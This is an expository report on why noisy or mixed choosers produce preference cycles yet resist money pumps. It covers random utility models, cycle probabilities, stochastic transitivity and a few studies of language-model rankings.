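# Why noisy choosers produce preference cycles but are hard to money-pump

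## Choice probabilities, random utility and the money pump

In decision theory, a person who prefers A to B ranks A higher and tends to pick it when both are on offer. Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C. Most theories of rational choice require this. Any theory in which each option has a number and the chooser picks the option with the highest number must require it, because the ordering of numbers is transitive. The simplest violation is a cycle, in which the chooser picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. With three options, a forced choice from each of the three pairs can produce eight patterns. Six fit some ranking, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction.

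### The money pump

The best-known argument against cyclic preferences goes back to a story in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955), which credits Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with inspiring it. A cynical department head offers a Mr. S. three jobs: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500, or assistant professor at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers full professor to associate because the higher rank is worth more to him than $500, and he prefers associate to assistant for the same reason. But he prefers assistant to full professor because the $1,000 difference in salary outweighs the difference in rank. He has a decent reason for each preference, yet whichever job he takes, he likes another one better.

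The department head then offers to move Mr. S. from assistant to associate professor for $25, and he pays. He pays another $25 to move from associate to full professor. As he is leaving, the department head remembers that Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor than a full professor, and offers to arrange that too. A third $25 payment would return him to the assistant professorship, $75 poorer.

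The name "money pump" dates only from 1965, according to the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends this kind of reasoning. He also doubts that the 1955 example was meant to show exploitation. Its point may have been only that Mr. S. would regret any choice he made, though later writers took it to be about exploitation.

The general version needs three items, a fee and a trader, called the bookie. Suppose the chooser holds C and each swap costs $1. The bookie offers B for C, then A for B, then C for A. The chooser prefers each new item to the one in hand and pays each time. After three swaps the chooser holds C again and has lost $3, and nothing in their preferences prevents another round.

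The money pump works only if the chooser's preferences stay the same throughout. If the chooser stops preferring C to A after the second swap, they refuse the third offer and keep A, having paid $2 for the item they now like best. Davidson and colleagues allowed for this, saying they would reconsider their verdict on Mr. S. if they learned that he had changed his mind about the full and assistant professorships along the way.

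The chooser must also accept every swap that looks favourable after the fee. Gustafsson defends half of this with a principle about rational preference: someone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, and so will give up something for it, perhaps a very small amount. The other half, that the chooser judges each offer as if no more were coming, is more doubtful. A chooser who knows the whole sequence can reason back from its end. The last swap will look attractive once offered, so accepting the second swap means ending with C and a loss of $3. Keeping B after one payment is better, so the chooser buys B for $1 and stops. Gustafsson concedes that foresight defeats the standard pump, and constructs other versions to exploit choosers who have it.

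Finally, the bookie has to know the cycle and its direction. If the offers run in reverse (A for C, then B for A, then C for B), the same chooser turns down the first one because they already prefer C to A. How much the bookie should be allowed to know is disputed. Gustafsson holds that losing to someone with better information need not be a sign of irrationality, so a convincing pump must work on a chooser who knows in advance what offers are coming.

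### Choice probabilities

Experiments rarely find that people always give the same answer when asked which of two options they prefer, though the argument so far assumes they do. In *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, Birnbaum and Schmidt (2009) asked 127 college students to choose between each pair of three options: a 50% chance of $100, a 90% chance of $50, and $37 for certain. The students saw each pair twice in one sitting, with the options' positions swapped the second time, and only 76 gave the same three answers both times. They repeated the procedure after about twenty minutes of other tasks, and 45 of the 127 gave the same three answers on all four occasions. Some of the switching may be a reaction to the options' positions on the screen, but Strzalecki's *Stochastic Choice Theory* reports that the fraction of reversals in the wider literature is substantial whether minutes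 or days separate the trials.

Language models' choices vary for a more mechanical reason. A model scores each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and in ordinary use the software picks one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be picked. So the same question about the same two options can get different answers on different runs.

Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, discussed five ways to handle such data. A theorist can call every deviation a mistake by the subject. A second option is to deny that the options were the same, since a dollar now differs from a dollar in ten minutes. (Davidson and his co-authors had made a similar move in 1955 to protect transitivity against changes of taste, by counting an item at one time and the same item later as two alternatives.) A third approach treats every reversal, and every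 cycle, as indifference, though Davidson and Marschak thought that this would probably find indifference everywhere. The last two use probability. Some experimenters had used it only to define indifference, as choosing each option half the time, while Davidson and Marschak made it part of the theory itself.

The basic quantity is the choice probability p(A,B), the chance that a chooser offered A and B picks A. If the chooser has to pick one of the two, p(A,B) + p(B,A) = 1. An experimenter estimates p(A,B) by offering the same choice repeatedly. If the chooser picks A in 20 of 30 trials, the estimate is two thirds.

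In *Moderate Utility*, He and Natenzon point out that econometricians who study demand usually read p(A,B) as the share of a population that prefers A, whereas psychologists and experimental economists read it as the variability of one individual's choices. A figure of 60% could come from one person who picks A 60% of the time, or from a population in which 60% of people always pick A and the rest never do. No individual in that population is noisy, and a bookie would need to treat the two cases differently.

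### Fixed utilities plus noise

The oldest formal account of wavering comes from psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone noted that a judge comparing the same two handwriting specimens on different occasions does not always call the same one better. He supposed that the impression of excellence each specimen produces fluctuates around a most common value, and that the judge picks whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment. He defined his scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. In the simplest of his five cases, the fluctuations have the same spread for every specimen and are uncorrelated between the two specimens in a pair.

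Put "utility" in place of "excellence" and this becomes the fixed-utility noise model. Each option has one utility that never changes. At every choice, a fresh random error is added to the utility of each option on offer, with all the errors independent and drawn from the same distribution, and the chooser takes the option with the higher total. Two later routes led to the version now in most common use. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce, in work of 1959, gave each option a positive number and set the odds of choosing A over B equal to the ratio of their numbers. In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden developed the multinomial logit model for studying consumer choice; *Probabilising the consumer*, a history of the subject, describes the attempts by economists in the 1950s that came before it. For two options, both routes lead to the logit formula:

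p(A,B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)/s))

Here uA and uB are the two utilities and s is the noise scale, which sets the size of the random error. If the utilities are equal, the exponential is 1 and the probability of choosing A is one half. If uA exceeds uB by s, the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A lead of 2s gives 88% and a lead of 3s gives 95%. The probability approaches 100% as the lead grows but never reaches it, so the chooser sometimes picks B even when A has a much higher utility.

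The formula depends only on the ratio of the utility gap to the noise scale, so a choice probability of 73% could come from a large gap with a lot of noise or a small gap with little noise. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by measuring the gap in money. Suppose a chooser picks A over B 73% of the time, and the experimenter attaches a charge to A and raises it until the choices split evenly. If that happens at $2, A is worth $2 more than B to this chooser. Since 73% corresponds to a gap of one noise unit, the noise scale is also $2. This assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the chooser throughout, which is reasonable for small sums. With the same $2 gap, a noise scale of $1 would have produced 88%, and a noise scale of $10 would have produced 55%.

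The exact percentages rest on stronger assumptions than the basic premise that people are more likely to choose what they prefer more strongly. In *Probabilistic Choice Induced by Strength of Preference*, Cavagnaro and Regenwetter (2023) develop the theory from that premise alone. They treat the specific curves of the logit and the probit, its normal-distribution counterpart, as assumptions made for convenience.

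Using a single noise scale for every pair is a stronger assumption, and it fails when one option is slightly but obviously better. With a noise scale of $2, the formula gives a barely more than 50% chance of choosing six cents over five, but practically everyone would take the six cents every time. Davidson and Marschak described a related problem. People always choose six cents over five, and they also always choose a large sum over nothing. If equal choice probabilities meant equal differences in utility, the extra cent would matter as much as the large sum. They had no full solution and designed their experiments to avoid such comparisons. The model is most believable when the options differ in kind and the choice is difficult, such as between a job with more prestige and one with more pay.

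### Two meanings of "random utility"

Economists and psychologists often call the fixed-utility noise model a random utility model. They also use that name for a broader model, which goes back to Block and Marschak's *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (1959). In the broader model, the chooser has a collection of transitive rankings and, for each choice, follows one randomly selected ranking without error. The probability p(A,B) is then the total probability of all the rankings that put A above B. These rankings don't have to be variations on one true order.

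*Transitivity of Preferences*, by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, gives an example in which someone with a transitive ranking every day still produces a cycle over many choices. A doctoral student meets his advisor three times a week and each time offers her a choice of two places on campus. Over many meetings, she picks the alumni centre (A) over the library (B) two thirds of the time, B over the coffee shop (C) two thirds of the time, and C over A two thirds of the time. The student begins to doubt her rationality. But she teaches in a different building on each of the three days and always picks whichever place is nearer. Her ranking by distance changes with the day: A, B, C on Mondays; B, C, A on Wednesdays; and C, A, B on Fridays. Two of the three rankings put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A.

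No fixed-utility noise model can produce those figures. In the logit formula, A wins more than half the time only if uA is greater than uB, so the advisor's record would require uA to be greater than uB, uB greater than uC, and uC greater than uA. Every fixed-utility noise model is, however, a mixture of rankings, because at each moment the utilities plus their errors put the options in some order. A result proved for every mixture of rankings therefore also holds for fixed-utility models, but a result proved only for fixed-utility models may not hold for the advisor. This is easy to miss because the two classes share a name. He and Natenzon use "random utility model" for the broad class, while Regenwetter and colleagues use "random utility" for models in Thurstone's tradition. This report uses "mixture of rankings" for the broad class and "fixed-utility noise model" for the narrow one.

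Davidson and colleagues had already seen the problem that mixtures raise for the money pump. Mr. S. makes his three choices at different times, and each could come from a momentary ranking that is entirely rational. They answered by treating a preference as a disposition that lasts over a period, and particular choices as evidence for it. On that view, a cycle in someone's choices is a reason to suspect cyclic preferences, but the strength of that reason depends on what else could have produced the cycle. Noise alone could produce one, since a chooser who tosses a fair coin for each of the three pairs will choose in a cycle one time in four.

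A money pump requires someone who is disposed to choose in cycles. Birnbaum and Schmidt say that someone who systematically violates transitivity, and will pay a little for each preferred item, could become a money pump. A bookie who has seen only one cycle in a noisy chooser's answers doesn't know that the next three answers will repeat it, and the fee the bookie has to charge makes each swap less attractive.

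## Two ways consistent choosers produce cyclic data

People with consistent preferences can produce a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, in two ways. A chooser with one ranking can make mistakes that happen to form a cycle. Or the data can mix answers from several consistent rankings, which belong to different people or to one person at different times. An accidental cycle tends to disappear as more answers come in, while a cycle from mixed rankings gets clearer.

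### One answer per pair

Suppose a chooser answers three questions once each (A or B, B or C, C or A) and the errors in the three answers are independent. The chance of picking A over B, B over C and C over A is the product of the three choice probabilities. The chance of the reverse cycle is the product of the three opposite probabilities, so the total is:

P(cycle) = p(A,B) p(B,C) p(C,A) + p(B,A) p(C,B) p(A,C)

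For an indifferent chooser, who in effect tosses a coin each time, this is 1/8 + 1/8, or 25%.

A logit chooser who ranks A one noise unit above B, and B one noise unit above C, picks A over B 73.1% of the time, B over C 73.1% of the time, and A over C 88.1% of the time. The probability of choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A is 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.119, or about 6.4%. The reverse cycle has a probability of 0.269 × 0.269 × 0.881, also about 6.4%. In total, 12.7% of sets of answers are cycles, or about one in eight. If neighbouring options are three noise units apart, this falls to about one in 220.

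Errors more often produce a consistent but wrong ranking than a cycle. In the example with one-unit gaps, the chooser's three answers match the true ranking 47% of the time, form a consistent but wrong ranking 40% of the time, and form a cycle the other 13%. An experimenter who looks only for cycles will miss about three quarters of the sets that contain a mistake.

In a fixed-utility noise model, the probability of a cycle can't exceed the 25% that comes from pure guessing. Call the three options A, B and C, from highest to lowest utility, and let x be the larger of p(A,B) and p(B,C). The utility gap between A and C is at least as wide as the gap between A and B or between B and C, so p(A,C) is at least x. A cycle is most likely when p(A,C) equals x, and its probability is then x(1 − x), which is never more than a quarter. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*,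 give the same 25% ceiling for models that add random errors to a transitive core preference.

The 25% ceiling fails if some pairs are much more error-prone than others for reasons unrelated to utility. *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) analyses choices between gambles with a model that allows each pair its own error rate. Under such a model, a chooser who truly ranks A, B, C might make mistakes 5% of the time on A against B and on B against C, but 40% of the time on A against C, perhaps because that question is badly laid out. The formula then gives a 36% chance of a cycle. This pattern is odd, since A and C are furthest apart in the ranking and should be the easiest to distinguish. But because it is possible, a cycle rate above 25% isn't enough to refute a single true ranking with errors.

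### Which way the cycle runs

A money pump has to run in the right direction, so a bookie would also want to know whether noise favours one direction. In the logit model, the two cycles are equally likely for any utilities, as they were in the example. The odds of picking A over B are exp((uA − uB)/s). When the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are multiplied, the exponents add up to zero, because each utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The product is therefore 1, so p(A,B)p(B,C)p(C,A) equals p(B,A)p(C,B)p(A,C).

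Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, call this equality Luce's product rule and attribute the characterisation based on it to Luce and Suppes (1965). Conversely, if three choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 obey the rule, some set of logit utilities reproduces them. One can set C's utility to zero and derive the utilities of A and B from their odds against C. The rule then guarantees that these utilities also give the right odds for A against B. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm extend the rule to choices from larger menus and interpret it to mean that violations of transitivity are not systematic, because neither direction of a cycle is more likely than the other.

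The equality also holds for a group of logit choosers with different utilities. Each person is as likely to produce one cycle as the other, so the group's expected counts of the two cycles are equal.

The two possible cycles are equally likely under logit noise but not under probit noise, where errors follow a normal distribution. If a probit chooser picks A over B and B over C 73.1% of the time, as before, it picks A over C 89.1% of the time instead of 88.1%. The cycle A over B, B over C, C over A then has a probability of 5.8%, and the reverse cycle has a probability of 6.4%. The first cycle requires one large error, on the pair that is furthest apart, while the reverse requires two smaller ones. Large errors are rarer under the normal distribution than under the logit, so the first cycle is less common.

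An imbalance of that size would be hard to detect in an experiment, but unequal error rates can produce a far bigger one. In the example with error rates of 5%, 5% and 40%, the chooser produces one cycle 36% of the time and the other about 0.2% of the time. Some researchers have treated experiments in which one cycle turns up more often than its reverse as evidence of intransitive preferences. Birnbaum and Gutierrez point out that this evidence remains controversial, because a purely transitive model with random errors can also produce the asymmetry. A lopsided count of cycles is therefore good evidence against the logit model but much weaker evidence against transitive preferences.

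### More items

With more than three items, researchers usually count how many triads, or sets of three items, contain a cycle. When every pair has an answer, checking triads is enough to detect any cycle, because any longer cycle includes three items that form a cycle themselves. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed this count in 1940 to measure how consistent a judge is. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) describes Kendall and Babington Smith's results and extends the statistical theory.

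If a judge guesses on every pair, each triad has a one in four chance of being cyclic. Ten items contain 120 triads, so about 30 will be cyclic. Kendall and Babington Smith worked out the largest possible number of cyclic triads, which is 40 for ten items. They defined a coefficient of consistency as 1 minus the ratio of the actual count to this maximum. A perfectly consistent judge scores 1, and a judge who guesses on ten items scores 0.25 on average. With 100 items, guessing makes an average of 40,425 of the 161,700 triads cyclic, which is close to the maximum of 41,650.

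With more items, a guesser is also less likely to avoid cycles altogether. Birnbaum and Gutierrez note that five items require ten comparisons, which can come out in 1,024 ways, and only 120 of these are transitive. A guesser would therefore avoid cycles about 12% of the time. With ten items, the chance is about one in ten million.

For a judge who has a ranking, the effect of adding items depends on where the new items fall. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) consider a logit judge and items spaced equally along the utility scale, so each new item makes the scale longer. Almost all cycles then come from triads of close neighbours, since the judge rarely confuses distant items. The expected number of cyclic triads grows in proportion to the number of items, n, while the total number of triads grows as n³, so the cyclic share shrinks as 1/n². Chatterjee and Bhattacharya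 instead model new items drawn at random from the same population as the old ones, which makes the scale more crowded but not longer. The expected share of cyclic triads is then the same for every n.

Pokharel and colleagues compared their theoretical result with the behaviour of three small language models. The models judged which of two households seeking homeless services was more vulnerable, or which of two emergency patients needed care more urgently. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to 0.1, a low setting. The models' consistency scores imply that between about 2% and 5% of triads were cyclic. This share barely changed with the number of items, which the researchers contrast with the declining share in the equally spaced model. But they varied the number of items by taking random subsets of a single collection of comparisons. A random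 subset has the same cyclic share on average as the full collection, whatever caused the cycles, so the nearly constant share can't show whether the models' errors follow a logit curve.

### More answers per pair

Asking each question several times and using the majority answer reduces the effect of noise, though more slowly than one might expect. If a logit chooser picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, the logit formula implies that they pick A over C about 69% of the time. With one answer per pair, the chance of a cycle is about 22%.

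If the experimenter asks each question five times and records the majority answer, that answer favours A over B with probability 68%, B over C with probability 68%, and A over C with probability 83%. With these in place of the original choice probabilities, the cycle formula gives a chance of about 16%, so asking five times as many questions removes only a quarter of the cycles. With 25 answers per pair the chance falls to about 4%, and with 51 answers per pair, which requires 153 questions about three options, it is below 1%.

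The product rule no longer holds once the experimenter takes the majority answer for each pair. With 51 answers per pair, both cycles are very rare, but the one in which B beats A, C beats B and A beats C is about three times as likely as its reverse, even though this chooser's individual answers follow the logit formula exactly. A test based on the product rule should therefore use the individual answers.

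Repeating the questions doesn't make cycles less likely if the chooser is exactly indifferent. With any odd number of answers per pair, the majority is equally likely to favour either option, so the chance of a cycle stays at 25%. Repetition helps little more when the chooser is nearly indifferent. If someone picks A over B 51% of the time, it takes about 9,600 answers for the majority to have a 97.5% chance of favouring A. A researcher who tests many triads of options that the chooser regards as nearly equal should therefore expect several majority cycles in an experiment of normal length.

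### Several rankings behind one majority

The doctoral student who picked the nearest meeting place never made a mistake, but her choices still formed a majority cycle because her ranking rotated from A, B, C on Mondays to B, C, A on Wednesdays and C, A, B on Fridays. This pattern is usually named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied majority voting in the eighteenth century. If three voters each held one of these rankings, a two-thirds majority would prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

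The three rankings don't need equal support. If every voter holds one of them, the majorities form a cycle as long as each ranking has less than half the votes. For example, only voters with the ranking B, C, A put B above A, so A beats B if those voters are fewer than half. The same reasoning applies to the other two pairs. Voters with the opposite rankings (A, C, B; C, B, A; and B, A, C) work against the cycle, and if all six rankings are equally common, every pair splits evenly.

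With more options, each preference in the cycle can have more support. For example, ten rankings of ten options could each start one place further along the same list and wrap around at the end. Nine of the ten rankings would then put the first option above the second, nine would put the second above the third, and so on, until nine put the last above the first.

Repeating the questions makes a cycle more likely with this mixture, but less likely with noise. Suppose a chooser draws one of Condorcet's three rankings afresh, with equal probability, for every question. With one answer per pair, the chance of a cycle is 8/27 + 1/27, or one third. If the majority of five answers decides each pair, the chance rises to 50%. It reaches 88% with 25 answers and 98% with 51. So if a cycle becomes firmer as an experimenter repeats the questions, independent error around fixed utilities is no longer a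 good explanation, but the cycle could still come from either a truly cyclic preference or a mixture of rankings.

The most common way to get such a mixture by accident is to pool the answers of different people. Birnbaum and Gutierrez use Condorcet's three rankings to show that group data can have a two-thirds majority on every link of a cycle even though each person's preferences are transitive. A bookie could not money-pump this group, because no member would agree to all three swaps. Pooling can also hide cycles. If half the members of a group prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the other half have the reverse preferences, then everyone's preferences are cyclic, but the pooled data show an even split on every pair and the group looks indifferent.

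Asking each person the same question twice helps separate these cases. If 60% of a group always pick A over B and the rest always pick B, nobody changes their answer, but if every member picks A 60% of the time, independently on each occasion, 48% will change theirs. Birnbaum and Gutierrez use such reversals to estimate how often people make mistakes on each pair. If people make mistakes at a rate e, the share who change their answer should be 2e(1 − e), so a reversal rate of 32% implies an error rate of 20%. This estimate doesn't depend on whether anyone's preferences are transitive, so it is useful in a test of transitivity.

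Researchers who study language models can create the same problem by pooling over prompts. Suppose a model reliably ranks A over B over C under one wording of the instructions, B over C over A under another, and C over A over B under a third. A researcher who averages over the wordings to cancel out their quirks would find a cycle that no single wording produces. Pokharel and colleagues note that language models' outputs are sensitive to prompt framing and option order. This sensitivity makes a mixture of rankings plausible, but it isn't evidence that the rankings rotate as they do in Condorcet's example.

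Sensitivity to order can also look like noise. Suppose a model always picks whichever option comes first. If the researcher randomises the order and asks about each pair once, a quarter of all triads will be cyclic on average, the same as if the model had tossed a coin. Yet anyone who knows the order, including a bookie who chooses it, can predict every answer. To tell whether pooled answers come from one noisy ranking or several stable ones, a researcher must record the prompt behind each answer and fit both kinds of statistical model.

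Pooling also happens within one person, as it did with the student. The result then depends largely on how long each state lasts. The one-third figure assumes that the chooser draws a new ranking for every question. If the student's advisor asks all three questions on the same day, the answers are never cyclic, and the cycle appears only when the advisor combines answers from several days. Pokharel and colleagues make a similar point about ranking methods. A method that picks a ranking at random and reports every comparison according to it would be consistent within each run but would give a different ranking on the next. They also describe the opposite case, a method that reports the same cycle every time, which would be stable from run to run but inconsistent within each one.

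The timing of the questions can also produce a cycle. Suppose the advisor offers a choice between A and B only on Mondays, B and C only on Wednesdays, and C and A only on Fridays. The student picks A, then B, then C, which produces the same cycle every week. Repeating the questions for more weeks would not weaken the cycle. The advisor would have to ask about all three pairs on the same day to discover that she is consistent.

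### Options that vary in different ways

In the Condorcet mixture, the options vary together. When the student teaches near a different building, the distances to all three places change. In 1959 Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła showed that majority cycles can arise even if each option varies independently of the others. Morrison's *Intransitive Dice* (2013) describes their paper as a short note that didn't mention dice, although dice later made the idea famous.

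Butler and Pogrebna illustrate the paradox with three investment portfolios. Portfolio A yields $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million with probability 1/3. Portfolio B always yields $3 million. Portfolio C yields $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million with probability 2/3. The returns are independent, and a fund manager will reward a broker for picking the portfolio that does best.

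A beats B when A yields $4 million, and B beats C when C yields $2 million. Each happens with probability 2/3. C beats A if C yields $5 million (probability 1/3), or if C yields $2 million and A yields $1 million (probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9), for a total probability of 5/9. So a broker who wants the best chance of winning each two-way contest should pick A over B, B over C, and C over A. All three portfolios have an average return of $3 million, so a broker who cared only about the average would be indifferent between them.

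Butler and Pogrebna conclude that a cyclic preference can be advantageous for someone with this incentive. That seems right for isolated two-way contests. The returns in their example can also be read as momentary utilities, which matters more here. On this reading, A usually feels like a 4 but sometimes a 1, B always feels like a 3, and C usually feels like a 2 but sometimes a 5. A chooser who always takes whichever option feels better at the time will show a majority cycle. The three utilities form an ordinary ranking at any moment, so this chooser's decisions come from a mixture of rankings.

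This chooser's errors have different shapes for different options, so it isn't a fixed-utility noise model. When two errors come from the same distribution, their difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so the option with the higher fixed utility wins more than half the time and majorities follow the order of the utilities. Normal errors would give the same result even if their spreads differed, because the difference between two independent normal variables is also normal. The portfolio cycle depends on skew, since A has an occasional bad outcome and C has an occasional good one.

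Independence limits how strong a cycle can be. The weakest link in a three-option cycle can have a probability of 2/3 when the cycle comes from Condorcet's rotated rankings, but at most (√5 − 1)/2, or about 61.8%, when the options vary independently. For longer cycles of independent options, *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities* (2020) reports a limit of 75%, which mathematicians found in the 1960s. With rotated rankings, the support for every link approaches 100% as the number of options grows. A long cycle with 90% support on every link therefore can't come from options that vary independently.

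### How often random samplers cycle

These limits apply to the choice probabilities. Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, ask how often three individual answers will form a cycle if the chooser compares options by random sampling. For each question, the chooser draws a new value from each of the two options and picks the option with the higher value. For example, a person might choose between two restaurants by recalling one visit to each.

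The probability of a cycle is provably at most 8/27, or 29.6%. The portfolio example reaches this maximum. One cycle has probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 5/9 = 20/81 and its reverse has probability 4/81, for a total of 8/27. The probability of a cycle in any one direction is at most 1/4.

Rubinstein and Segal prove that if a chooser draws a new ranking for each question, the chance of a cycle is at most one third, whatever the mixture of rankings. Any ranking agrees with one or two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the probabilities of these three choices add up to between 1 and 2, a condition known as the triangle inequality. Their product is the chance of a cycle in that direction, and for a given total S it is largest when the three are equal. The same holds for the reverse cycle, so the chance of a cycle in either direction is at most (S/3)³ + ((3 − S)/3)³. This is largest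 when S is 1 or 2, where it equals 1/27 + 8/27, or one third. Condorcet's three rankings with equal weights reach this limit. Butler and Pogrebna give 8/27 as the maximum for random transitive preferences, but that figure covers only one direction of the cycle.

Memory makes cycles rarer. Rubinstein and Segal consider a chooser who compares A with B, keeps the value drawn for B when comparing it with C, and then compares the value drawn for C with a new draw for A. A cycle occurs only if the four values steadily rise or steadily fall in the order they were drawn. If the three options have identical distributions, the four values are equally likely to come in any of 24 orders, two of which produce a cycle. The probability of a cycle is therefore 1/12, compared with 1/4 for a chooser who forgets every value. Over all possible options, the highest probability of a cycle for the chooser with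 memory is 1/4.

The order of the questions now matters too. Suppose A is worth 3 or 0 with equal probability, B is always worth 2, and C is always worth 1. If the chooser starts with A against B and continues as above, a quarter of the sequences are cyclic. If the chooser starts with B, then B gets the second draw, and because its value never changes, no cycle can occur. Rubinstein and Segal imagine a master of ceremonies who picks the best starting point to keep the chooser consistent. This lowers the maximum share of cyclic sequences to 1/16 when each option has two possible values, and to about 9% when each has three. In the two-value case, a master of ceremonies who can also see the result of the first comparison before choosing the next can eliminate cycles completely. Rubinstein and Segal contrast this helper with the bookie of the money-pump argument, who would want to order the questions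 to produce cycles.

Rubinstein and Segal take these low limits as a warning about experiments that find few cycles. Researchers tend to read such results as a transitive preference with occasional mistakes, but a chooser who has no settled preference and merely compares random samples would also be transitive most of the time. The limits also mean that a mixture that draws a new ranking for each question can't explain a chooser who gives cyclic answers well over a third of the time. The experimenter would then have to consider a truly cyclic preference, error rates that differ sharply between pairs, or a timetable like the advisor's that matches each question to a particular state.

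## Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

A count of cycles uses only part of the information in repeated choices. With enough repetitions, an experimenter can estimate p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(A,C) and ask whether a chooser with consistent preferences could have produced them. Ordinary transitivity applies to preferences, not to choice probabilities, so psychologists and economists have proposed several probabilistic versions. These differ in how often someone who usually picks A over B, and B over C, has to pick A over C.

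### The three conditions

Let p(A,B) be the probability that a chooser picks A over B, and suppose p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least 1/2. Weak stochastic transitivity (WST) requires p(A,C) to be at least 1/2 too. Moderate stochastic transitivity (MST) requires p(A,C) to be at least as high as the lower of p(A,B) and p(B,C), and strong stochastic transitivity (SST) requires it to be at least as high as the higher of the two. A chooser meets a condition only if it holds for every set of three options, however they are labeled.

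If p(A,B) is 0.6 and p(B,C) is 0.8, the thresholds for p(A,C) are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8:

| p(A,C) | WST | MST | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | meets | meets | meets |
| 0.70 | meets | meets | fails |
| 0.55 | meets | fails | fails |
| 0.40 | fails | fails | fails |

SST implies MST, because a probability at least as high as the higher of two others is also at least as high as the lower. MST implies WST, because the lower of the two is at least one half. The middle rows of the table show that neither converse is true.

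The three conditions apply to choice probabilities, so a chooser can satisfy even the strictest of them and still often give cyclic answers. Someone who tosses a coin for every choice meets all three, since every probability is 0.5, but when that person compares three options in pairs, the answers form a cycle a quarter of the time.

He and Natenzon use a slightly stricter version of MST, in which p(A,C) must exceed the lower of the other two probabilities unless all three are equal. Their version excludes 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6, which the definition above allows. No finite amount of data can distinguish the two versions, because it can't separate a probability of exactly 0.6 from one very slightly higher.

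### Fixed utilities imply SST

Every fixed-utility noise model satisfies SST. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A has the highest utility and C the lowest. The utility gap between A and C is therefore at least as wide as the gap between A and B or between B and C, so p(A,C) is at least as high as both p(A,B) and p(B,C). This holds for logit, probit and any other model whose errors are independent and identically distributed.

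The logit model is more specific than SST. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 are odds of 1.5 to 1 and 4 to 1, and logit odds multiply along a chain, so the odds of A over C must be 6 to 1, a probability of 85.7%. The probit model gives 86.3%. SST allows anything from 80% to 100%, so a researcher can test it without first deciding which curve is right.

A chooser can satisfy SST without fitting a fixed-utility noise model. As He and Natenzon note, Tversky and Russo proved in 1969 that SST is equivalent to a looser model called simple scalability, provided that no probability is exactly 0 or 1. In this model, each option has a single number, and the chance of picking A over B rises with A's number and falls with B's, but it need not be determined by the difference between them. A failure of SST is therefore evidence against every theory in which one number per option determines how often each option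 wins.

### Why sensible choosers fail SST

Such failures are common, and a story usually credited to the statistician L. J. Savage suggests why. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical to the first except for small improvements such as a bell. The child immediately chooses the second bicycle over the first, but hesitates as much as before when choosing between it and the pony.

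The child chooses the bicycle with a bell over the plain one every time, and the plain one over the pony half the time. SST would then require the child to choose the bicycle with a bell over the pony every time, even though a bell adds little value. The child's behaviour seems reasonable, because a bicycle with a bell is obviously better than the same bicycle without one, whereas comparing a bicycle with a pony means weighing many differences at once. Davidson and Marschak met the same difficulty when everyone chose six cents over five.

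Soltani, De Martino and Camerer found this pattern in a 2012 experiment with 21 Caltech students, which He and Natenzon describe. For each student, the experimenters adjusted a risky lottery and a safer one until the student was about equally likely to choose either. They then added a third lottery that dominated the safer one, meaning it was at least as good in both prize and chance of winning, and better in one. The students chose this third lottery over the safer one 95% of the time, but over the risky one only 78% of the time. SST requires them to choose it over the risky one at least 95% of the time, while MST requires only a little more than 50%.

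Tversky and Russo had found something similar in a task with right answers. They asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles was larger. When one rectangle was slightly larger and the two had similar shapes, the inmates were right 85% of the time. When the difference in area was the same but the shapes were different, they were right 67% of the time.

Both results come from groups, so neither proves that any individual finds some comparisons harder than others. Some inmates could have overestimated tall rectangles and others wide ones. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, shows how easily such differences produce the same pattern, using an experiment by John Clithero in which 31 people chose once between each pair of 17 snacks. KitKat beat M&M's 84% of the time, and M&M's beat Fruit Snacks 58% of the time. SST therefore requires KitKat to beat Fruit Snacks at least 84%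 of the time, but it did so only 61% of the time.

One could conclude that chocolate is hard to compare with fruit. But the same figures would come from a group in which nobody wavers:

| Ranking, best to worst | Share of the group |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 58% |
| Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 3% |

Another part of the experiment supports this reading by showing that tastes in this group were divided. The same people said ten times whether they preferred each snack to a third chocolate bar. For Fruit Snacks and M&M's, 26 of the 31 never changed either answer. Nine of them always put Fruit Snacks above the bar and M&M's below it, and six always did the reverse.

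If one treats the group as a single chooser, 42% of all snack triples fail SST and none fails the triangle inequality. In a much larger collection of judgments about which of two distorted images looks more like an original, Si finds that 30% of triples fail SST and 0.1% fail the triangle inequality. So when data come from a group, a failure of SST may only mean that people differ. To show that one person finds some comparisons harder than others, an experimenter needs repeated choices from that person.

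### Noise that varies with the pair

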